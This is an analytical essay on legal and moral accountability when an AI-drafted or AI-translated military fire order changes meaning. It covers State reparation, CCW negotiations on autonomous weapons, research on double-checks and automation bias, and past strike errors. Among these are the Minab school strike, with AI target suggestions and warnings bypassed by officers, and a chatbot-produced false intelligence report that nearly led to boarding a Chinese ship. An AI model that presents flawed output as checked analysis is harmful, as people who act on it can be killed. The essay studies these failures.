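A State owes reparation only if it broke a rule, and the law of war does not forbid every accidental death. If the convoy carried civilian patients, whether the State broke a rule would again depend on whether the brigade had taken the precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol. If its officers did everything feasible and shelled the ambulances through an honest mistake, the State has probably broken no rule and owes the families nothing under international law.

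The standard is still much easier to meet than the one for a war crime. On 5 June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft sent to attack Mekelle airport dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood that included a school, killing more than fifty civilians. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal the two States set up after the war, was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians. But in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without having to find any pilot guilty.

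A claim over the English version of the bridge order could succeed in the same way. A claim over the translated version would be harder to win, because a comparison may not have been feasible at the headquarters. The claimant could answer that the official who sent the brigade to work with an ally without a linguist is as much an organ of the State as the commander. It is uncertain whether a tribunal would look that far back, because Article 57 is addressed to those who plan or decide on the attack.

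The rules on State responsibility help least in the example as it stands, where the medical convoy is friendly. States owe reparation mainly to other States, and a State cannot owe it to itself. The families of its own medics depend on national law, which may give them a pension but not always a right to sue. If the medics belonged to an ally, that ally could have a claim in principle. But under NATO's Status of Forces Agreement, where it applies, members waive their claims against one another when service personnel die or are injured on duty.

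### Reparation and voluntary payments

A responsible State must make full reparation for the injury. In the *Chorzów Factory* case (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the illegal act. The Commission's articles list three forms of reparation. Restitution restores the earlier situation, which is impossible when people have died. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, such as medical treatment and a family's lost income. Satisfaction addresses harm that money cannot repair, through an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. The State must also stop any continuing breach and, if circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not happen again. For the bridge order, such a guarantee might be an instruction to compare every AI-drafted fire paragraph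 with its source.

Victims often cannot claim any of this themselves. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin and killed ten people. Survivors and relatives sued Germany, but the German Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2006. It held that the law of war gave the right to compensation to their State, not to them personally. If that State has lost the war, or has other interests at stake with the responsible State, it may never claim compensation.

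Many victims therefore receive only voluntary payments, which States call *ex gratia*. A State that makes one admits no breach and chooses the amount. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reported that American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan could make condolence payments, usually of no more than $2,500 for a death, as an expression of sympathy. The United States agreed to a much larger payment in 1996, of $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988. It did not accept legal liability, and Iran dropped its case at the International Court of Justice.

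Voluntary payments suit an honest mistake better than reparation does, because they can reach a family within weeks and the family does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. But a State that has paid without admitting a breach has no duty to find out how the condition disappeared from the order, which is a serious loss for families who want an explanation as much as money.

### What States agreed in Geneva

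Governments have argued about accountability for military AI mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. In 2022, the parties' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons affirmed that a State is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve such weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Like the philosophers, States disagree about accountability gaps. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some States want new rules to bridge these supposed gaps, while others, including Russia and the United States, argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reports.

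GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December 2025, includes the statement that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It would also have States ensure individual accountability by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, give users understandable displays and training, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war.

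The sentence rules out blaming the machine, but it does not guarantee that a person will be to blame. Under the same draft, States and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about the weapons, so an officer whose decision was reasonable on the information available could still have a good defence. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the sentence in March but argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapons. Sparrow's argument starts from much the same point.

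The principle was still in the draft when the group met for its last session. One delegation there particularly valued the recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines, according to a United Nations transcript. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed the fact that the latest revision kept human responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

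Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats pushed through other deletions on the final day. These included requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, and that people review the military targets an AI system has identified before a strike. Deleting the review requirement bears directly on the gap, because human review can give one person both foresight and control.

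The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted the last-minute changes but called the result a solid basis for further work. The report has little legal force. France had reminded the group that the text was not a treaty, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to human judgement do not require constant human control.

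The States then had to decide whether to turn the elements into law. Their review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, but it produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that States will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. Campaigners had counted 98 States that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus, so a few States could block a mandate. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept "negotiate", and that by half past three in the morning on the last night the text had been weakened to "elaborate". Løvold favours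 a treaty and thinks States that want one must now pursue it elsewhere.

Even a binding version of this text would not cover the bridge order. The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Neither the drafting tool nor a translator does any of these things, and in this case human officers chose the bridge and human gunners fired at it.

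Sending drones could change the answer. On the last day of the talks, in a session the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished between a particular group of targets that the attacking force has chosen and a category of targets from which the machine makes its own selection. A drone ordered to "attack supply trucks on the bridge from 0300" would be choosing within a category, so it would probably fall under the text. The software that turned the commander's words into that order might count as a component of the system if it worked closely enough with the drone. It would not count if it sent the same mistaken time to a human gun crew.

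## Whether partial reviews catch translation errors

The commander who signs the bridge order is relying on five officers' reviews. The Nuremberg judges were more willing than the Missouri court to excuse that kind of reliance. Which approach is fairer depends partly on how well such reviews work. The commander was unlucky if five reviews would normally catch a changed condition, but anyone who knew they would normally miss it had a reason not to sign.

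### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose that all five officers compare the draft with the transcript, and that each has an even chance of missing the changed condition. If their misses are independent, the error gets past two officers a quarter of the time and past all five about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

Something that misleads one officer may also mislead the next, because they have had similar training, they read the same tidy page, and the later ones may know that the earlier ones approved it. Engineers who study nuclear power plants have to allow for this when they estimate how often one mistake will follow another. They still rely on rules that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

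The rules start with N, the chance that a person would fail if the earlier failure had no influence, and raise it part of the way to 1. At "high dependence" they raise it halfway, to (1+N)/2. An officer who would miss the error half the time alone will miss it three-quarters of the time after a colleague has missed it. The error then gets past all five officers in 0.5 × 0.75⁴ of cases, or about 16 percent.

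| How the officers check | Later officer's chance of missing the error | Chance that it passes all five |
|---|---|---|
| All compare, independently | 50% | 3% |
| All compare, low dependence | 53% | 4% |
| All compare, moderate dependence | 57% | 5% |
| All compare, high dependence | 75% | 16% |
| All compare, complete dependence | 100% | 50% |
| Nobody compares | 100% | 100% |

The middle rows have a weak basis. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for their degrees of dependence and recommended revising them as data came in. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

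Yang and Park made a first attempt at a revision, using the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated how much a failure in the first raised the chance of a failure in the second. The increases ranged from 20 to 100 percent of the gap between the second action's usual chance of failure and certainty. In the bridge example, the error would then get through in 6 to 50 percent of cases. Yang and Park call the work preliminary, and each estimate rests on only one or two cases where both actions failed. The same student also performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence of how one officer's miss affects another's.

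The last row of the table, for the bridge order, doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Multiplying the chances makes sense only if the reviewers are looking for the same error, and these officers were looking for different ones. If none of them compares the texts, N is 1 for each officer, and the formula gives 1 at every level of dependence.

That may be a little harsh, since an officer checking the guns might wonder about the convoy. Suppose each of the five has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing the problem. The error then passes 77 percent of the time, and adding a sixth partial reviewer lowers that only to 74 percent. If one of the original five compared the texts instead, and still missed the change half the time, the figure would drop to 41 percent.

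### Sharing a check with someone else

These calculations treat each officer's effort as fixed. Psychologists have found that people sometimes try less hard at a task when they share it, an effect called social loafing. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has spent several years testing whether social loafing weakens safety checks.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several jobs at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some had a partner for the cross-checking and expected only the team's result to count. Each of them made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Other pairs expected individual feedback afterwards and checked about as carefully as people working alone, so having a partner did help.

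This is good evidence for holding each reviewer answerable by name. But people work harder at tasks they expect to be questioned about, so a fires officer who expects questions about the guns will check them.

In a headquarters, one officer often passes a document to the next. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes an earlier study in which she and a colleague had people check chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who could see the first checker's verdicts, and found them almost always right, checked less, but those who could not see the verdicts did not.

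In her 2024 experiments, participants searched for a rare letter E in 320 cloudy images made to resemble breast scans. In the first experiment, the second searcher could not see the first one's marks, and pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. In the other experiment, the second searcher saw marks that were complete and correct until the last quarter of the session, when the marks stopped but targets kept appearing. Second searchers spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first searchers. Even so, pairs found 67 percent of the targets in that last quarter, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

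A second complete check is therefore well worth having, even if the second person makes a little less effort. But both searchers in each pair looked over the whole image for the same letter. The five reviewers of the bridge order each checked for something different, and none checked for translation errors.

The first checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for faults in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the rest received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five faults. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

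Both groups spent the same time on the boards, uncovered about the same area and said they had worked hard. The researchers suspect that the people working after the robot were looking without taking in what they saw. If so, an inquiry could establish that each reviewer had the bridge order open for ten minutes and still not know how carefully anyone had read it. The difference was less than one fault per person in a small group of students, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how large it is.

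### Double-checks in hospitals

For decades, many hospitals have used a similar safeguard, requiring two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital through 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses completed some form of double-check for more than nine in ten. But they checked independently for only 36 doses, or 1 percent. For nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as what dose to expect.

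The researchers found no significant link between mandatory double-checking and fewer errors. When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower if nurses chose to do it. Perhaps people check better when they see a reason to, though careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second opinion. Each double-check took more than six minutes on average, a noticeable delay for a brigade with ninety minutes for a whole order.

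Other evidence is thin and mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of thirteen studies, found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses, though its researchers thought the gain might not matter clinically. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check.

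Double-checking could still be useful despite these results, because the researchers mostly measured something weaker than an independent check. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Marine planners who reconcile an order in one room, with the text on a screen, are checking together.

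McMullan and colleagues also found that people did better at matching items than at tasks that required analysing and combining information. Most of the checks on the bridge order were matching tasks. The operations officer matched 0300 with 0300, and the intelligence officer matched a map reference with a bridge. But someone comparing "until the medical convoy is across" with "from 0300" has to work out what the gunners would do under each wording if the convoy ran late. So even a headquarters that assigned this comparison should expect it to fail more often than its existing checks.

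### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, could weaken every check in the chain at once. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet saw pictures of ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer.

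The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. That study found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If this pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could lead them to trust it too much, and only further training would correct that.

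Of the rounds that the researchers counted, including those where the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the analysis covered only rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians hardly reacted to that information. If trained officers respond as the cadets did, a plain warning that a tool mishandles conditions would probably make them more careful.

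Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often. In about 45 percent of the counted rounds, they kept a wrong answer even though the AI had offered the right one. So officers do not simply believe whatever the screen shows them.

Still, the cadets had two advantages over the reviewers of the bridge order. They formed their own opinion before they heard the AI's, and in the counted rounds the picture contained everything they needed to check the AI's answer. A reviewer starts with the AI's translation and may never see the original. Kahn and colleagues also note that they tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. The second is closer to what happened at the bridge, where nothing prompted anyone to ask about the convoy.

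Better software may make this failing worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cymek describes a related problem among airport screeners and radiologists, who often miss things they rarely see. A better tool may still be worth adopting. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, and reviewers went from missing half of them to missing all of them, only a fifth as many would get through as before. The commander would be safer overall but would have less reason to credit the reviews.

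### Errors that read well

Reviewers are also more likely to catch a mistranslation if the resulting order doesn't make sense. If the AI had dropped the "no" from the commander's sentence, the order would have called for "fires on the bridge until the medical convoy is across". Surely somebody would have queried an instruction to shell the bridge while ambulances were crossing it. Replacing the "until" clause with a clock time leaves a sensible order, so the error is harder to notice. Changing "must" to "may" can be just as hard to notice. An order that the gunners "may" confirm the convoy's position before firing looks normal, but it makes the safeguard optional.

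Researchers have measured some of these errors in earlier software. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, tested translation in seventeen language directions and found that quality was more than 60 percent lower in some cases when a sentence contained a negation. Khoong and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. It translated 92 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese, but 2 percent of the Spanish translations and 8 percent of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm.

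Current models translate far better than the systems in those studies, though their error rate on military orders is still unknown. The older figures are more useful for identifying which languages and kinds of sentences are risky than for estimating current error rates. An ally's language could be riskier than Spanish if the software had less training text in it.

Readers seem to judge a translation largely by how well it reads. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Martindale and Carpuat found that people reacted strongly to clumsy translations but were much less concerned by fluent ones that got the meaning wrong. Clumsy wording used to be a useful warning of possible errors, but modern AI translations seldom contain it.

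People also miss many errors in fluent AI text in their own language. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* reports that 639 participants in an experiment on AI-assisted writing caught an average of 54 percent of twelve planted errors, and the best of the four groups caught 61 percent. The average is close to the even chance assumed in the table, although some of the planted errors, such as faulty logic, were visible on the page. The error in the bridge order is not visible to a reader who has only the translation.

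A commander who cannot read the translation can partly check it by having a machine translate it back into English. Mehandru and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied doctors deciding whether a machine-translated instruction was fit to give to a patient. Back-translation helped them detect harmful errors that an automatic quality score often missed. The second commander could have done the same in minutes, and might have read "fires on the bridge from 0300" in English. This weakens the excuse that no comparison was possible without a linguist, but does not remove it, because the second translation can add errors of its own or hide those in the first.

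### From the laboratory to a headquarters at night

None of these experiments tested a real staff reviewing a real order, and the differences could bias the results in either direction. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek said that the size of the problem will remain uncertain until researchers study skilled workers in their normal jobs. People in a laboratory know that someone is watching, which tends to keep them attentive, while an officer reviewing the third order of the week may feel less observed.

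Reviews are less reliable at night. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on human error notes that people think less well in the early hours, even if they are used to night shifts, and that attention typically drops after about half an hour of continuous monitoring. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed fourteen studies of why nurses skip or weaken their checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, time pressure and the lack of a free colleague. A headquarters planning a night attack has all of these problems. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work, as a captain may hesitate to question a colonel's.

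McMullan and colleagues found no link between interruptions and accuracy in their rail simulation, which seems to contradict the findings on nurses. But their participants had to finish the task, whereas in a hospital or a headquarters, an interruption may cause errors by preventing the check altogether.

Officers also have strengths that students in an experiment lack. They know the work, may know the people whose lives are at stake, and can talk to one another. A fires officer who has seen convoys run late might ask about this one unprompted. Such experience could raise the one-in-twenty chance in the earlier example, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has measured the effect and a commander can't count on it.

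A commander can therefore reasonably rely on the fires officer's word that the guns are in range, because the fires officer has checked the range and is good at doing so. But five such assurances do not confirm the meaning of the order. The first commander could have found this out by asking which of the five had read the transcript, and the second by asking who had seen the English.

Few commanders will have read research on circuit boards or chemotherapy, and it would be unfair to blame them for not knowing it. But the people who write an army's staff procedures have time to look at the evidence. If they require another signature instead of a comparison, they should have to explain what errors they expected the signature to catch.

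## Who was punished after past military errors

Supporters of a single answerable signer fear that when many officers share a review, the army will punish nobody. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests the opposite danger, that whoever was closest to the accident will be blamed. Past military errors offer some evidence on which happens. No investigator has shown that an AI or human mistranslation of an order caused any of the disasters described here. But in each case the error passed through a chain of trained people, as the bridge order did, and the armed forces then had to decide whom to punish.

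### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. American and allied aircraft were keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect its Kurdish population. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, along with Kurds who worked with them.

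An Air Force radar plane with a crew of nineteen controlled the airspace. Its controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning and marked the helicopters as friendly on their screens. When the fighter pilots reported an unidentified contact in the same area, a controller answered that he saw nothing there. The pilots also sent an electronic query, but it failed to identify the helicopters as friendly, partly because the helicopter crews were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. Nobody had told them to change it. The fighters and the helicopters were also on different radio frequencies.

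Captain Eric Wickson, the lead pilot, flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. He asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm. May replied "Tally two", which means only that he could see two aircraft, but Wickson took it as agreement. He told the radar plane that he was attacking, and a controller acknowledged the message. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter. The word "Reviewed" beside an officer's signature can be misread in the same way, as agreement that a translation is correct.

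The Air Force charged May with 26 counts of negligent homicide and several officers from the radar plane with dereliction of duty. After preliminary hearings, it dropped every case except the one against Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the controllers. A court-martial acquitted him in June 1995. Wang said the Air Force had made him a scapegoat. Prosecutors never charged Wickson, who had fired first. That summer General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, reviewed the personnel files and found that some officers' appraisals did not mention their part in the shootdown. He barred both pilots and several of the radar plane's officers from flying duties for three years.

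Scott Snook, an army officer mistakenly wounded by American aircraft in Grenada in 1983, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He could not explain the shootdown by a single culprit or broken part, so he proposed "practical drift", in which people's actions gradually move away from written procedure.

Drift begins when planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. On ordinary days the units hardly affect one another and the rules are a nuisance, so each unit adapts them to its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the adaptations become normal. When the units do depend on one another, each acts on its own habits and assumes that the others are still following the rules. In Iraq, the written rule kept all allied aircraft out of the zone until fighters had swept it. Helicopter crews had long been going in first, but the fighter pilots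 still relied on the rule and did not expect to find friendly helicopters there.

Vaughan's normalisation of deviance happens within one group, whereas Snook described several groups whose habits are each sensible but become dangerous in combination, without any of the groups seeing the combination. A brigade could drift in this way even if it required a comparison check. After thirty accurate AI drafts, the operations officer might start comparing only the ones that looked odd, while the commander kept signing in the belief that somebody compared them all.

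Drift explains well why the helicopters were in the zone before the fighters. It does not explain as well why May gave an unclear answer to a direct question, or why the pilots fired so soon at helicopters that were threatening nobody. Fogleman's flying bans seem fairer than either the homicide charges or the dropped cases, because they matched what individuals had failed to do without treating them as criminals.

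### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people. Afghan troops had asked American special forces for support against a building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital.

The US military's investigation found several failures. The gunship had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. After someone fired a missile at it, it moved to a more distant orbit, and from there the target's coordinates pointed its sensors at an open field. The crew instead looked for a building that fitted a spoken description relayed from the Afghans through the American ground commander and an air controller. The hospital seemed to fit. When the aircraft moved closer again,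 the coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

About a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's position to a headquarters at Bagram Airfield. The headquarters had access to the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but nobody there noticed that the two positions matched. This is similar to the missing comparison in the bridge order, since the same people had access to both texts and comparing them would have stopped the attack. MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack. Officers took about seventeen minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

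Kunduz is also the closest of these cases to an order that changed meaning as it was passed on. The ground commander and the gunship's crew used the same words for different buildings. But people relayed those words, apparently unchanged, and the error arose because the description also fit a hospital.

In April 2016 General Joseph Votel, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, announced that the military had disciplined sixteen people, including one general. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command, and nobody faced a court-martial. The investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but Votel said they had not committed war crimes because the failures were unintentional. MSF thought the penalties were far too light given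 the deaths and kept asking for an independent inquiry.

So a long chain does not always protect everyone in it from punishment. The military could discipline sixteen people because investigators had found specific things each had done wrong or failed to do, which is roughly how accountability divided by task should work. It is harder to say whether sixteen small penalties are an adequate response to 42 deaths. Because the military withheld the names, outsiders cannot match most of the penalties with the failures.

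### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed thirteen American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the Americans had intelligence that the next attack might involve a car of that type. They followed Ahmadi for about eight hours and read his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. They probably mistook water containers for explosives.

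Within days of the August 2021 drone strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul, General Mark Milley, the most senior U.S. military officer, called it a "righteous strike." After *New York Times* reporters traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike, General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, admitted the mistake and said he was fully responsible.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in the circumstances. He found no breach of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and left discipline to the commanders. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendation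 of McKenzie and another general to punish nobody.

McKenzie's case illustrates Thompson's complaint about leaders who take responsibility. He publicly accepted responsibility, received no announced penalty, and then advised on whether any of his subordinates should be penalized.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with Kunduz is that investigators there could point to steps that people had skipped, such as checking the target against the list of protected sites. In Kabul, by Said's account, the team worked in good faith but reached the wrong conclusion. On that reasoning, the five reviewers of the bridge order would probably escape punishment, because each completed the assigned check. The commander probably would too, unless someone could show that comparing the texts was an expected step.

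### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged thirteen or under. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, then lowered the figure to 156. The school was sending its pupils home because the war had begun, and many parents had not yet arrived.

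The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

American records were out of date. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. An analyst had flagged the change at the site in 2019, but in a software tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Office of Senator Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes*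 (2026) complains that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the school as a target.

Each revalidation was supposed to be a fresh check. If the reviewers mainly consulted the existing record, they were only comparing it with itself, as the operations officer did when looking up 0300 in the timetable. Public accounts do not explain how the revalidations were done, and they disagree about what the military believed it was hitting. One source told the Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

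The most damaging allegation is that senior officers bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reported this for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If that is true, they had far less excuse than the commander of the bridge order. They are more like the version of that commander who has heard that the tool alters conditions and signs anyway.

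Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, has asked more broadly what legal consequences follow when the intelligence behind a strike is wrong. The answer depends heavily on what those involved could have checked.

How much AI contributed is still in dispute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to pick out the school. Officials told The New York Times that month that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. By September, officials involved in the internal review had listed overreliance on AI among the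 contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and the headline overstates the article, which lists AI as one of several causes.

Both accounts can be true. The wrong label was years older than the war, so AI probably did not create it. But software that helps produce a thousand targets in a day leaves people less time to question each one and makes it easier to ignore a warning that the data is old.

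Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that even if Claude had played a part, the strike did not break the company's limits on use, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA. This may be right about the company's rules, but as an answer to who is accountable, it is the simple view that the signer is responsible for everything, and it leaves out what that person could see when making the call.

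The inquiry has moved slowly. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Reuters (2026) described it as an administrative inquiry whose findings can support disciplinary action. Cohen reports that the general submitted findings in April and that Central Command, which carried out the strike, was still holding them in July.

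The third stage of the damage assessment, a full study of the imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources blame senior leaders who feared an embarrassing result. They point out that a similar assessment in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and that Hegseth's department later fired the head of the agency responsible. An American official told CNN instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of people.

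In June, the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were starting a joint review of the whole war, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026). Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings on Minab. Trump told an interviewer in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". The review was still unreleased in September, and none of these accounts mentions a penalty for anyone.

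### The report on a Chinese ship

A near miss during the same war involved AI much more directly. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026 claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

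An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report.

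Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial or government chatbot.

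This was an intelligence report, not an order, and the AI got the facts wrong before it did any formatting, whereas the error in the bridge order arose during formatting. In both cases, though, a tidy document in the expected form moved through a headquarters, and its readers took the form as a sign that someone had checked the contents. The ship was saved because somebody finally went back to the source, which the brigade had not done.

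CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The account does not mention anyone being disciplined. The analyst is the obvious person to blame, having passed on a chatbot's answer without checking it. But CNN also found that the armed forces had no single standard for verifying AI output, so a prosecutor would struggle to show which duty the analyst had neglected. The officers who launched aircraft based on one report would also have to explain their decision.

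### Penalties and rank

The table lists these cases from the heaviest known penalty to the lightest. The only one in which a court convicted someone is the death of Lance Corporal Rother, a Marine left behind in the Californian desert.

| Case | Deaths | Heaviest known penalty | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rother, 1988 | 1 | Dismissal and confinement by court-martial, partly for unrelated offences | A first lieutenant |
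| Black Hawks, 1994 | 26 | Three-year flying bans; one court-martial ended in acquittal | Two pilots (a captain and a lieutenant colonel) and several officers of the radar plane; the acquitted officer was a captain |
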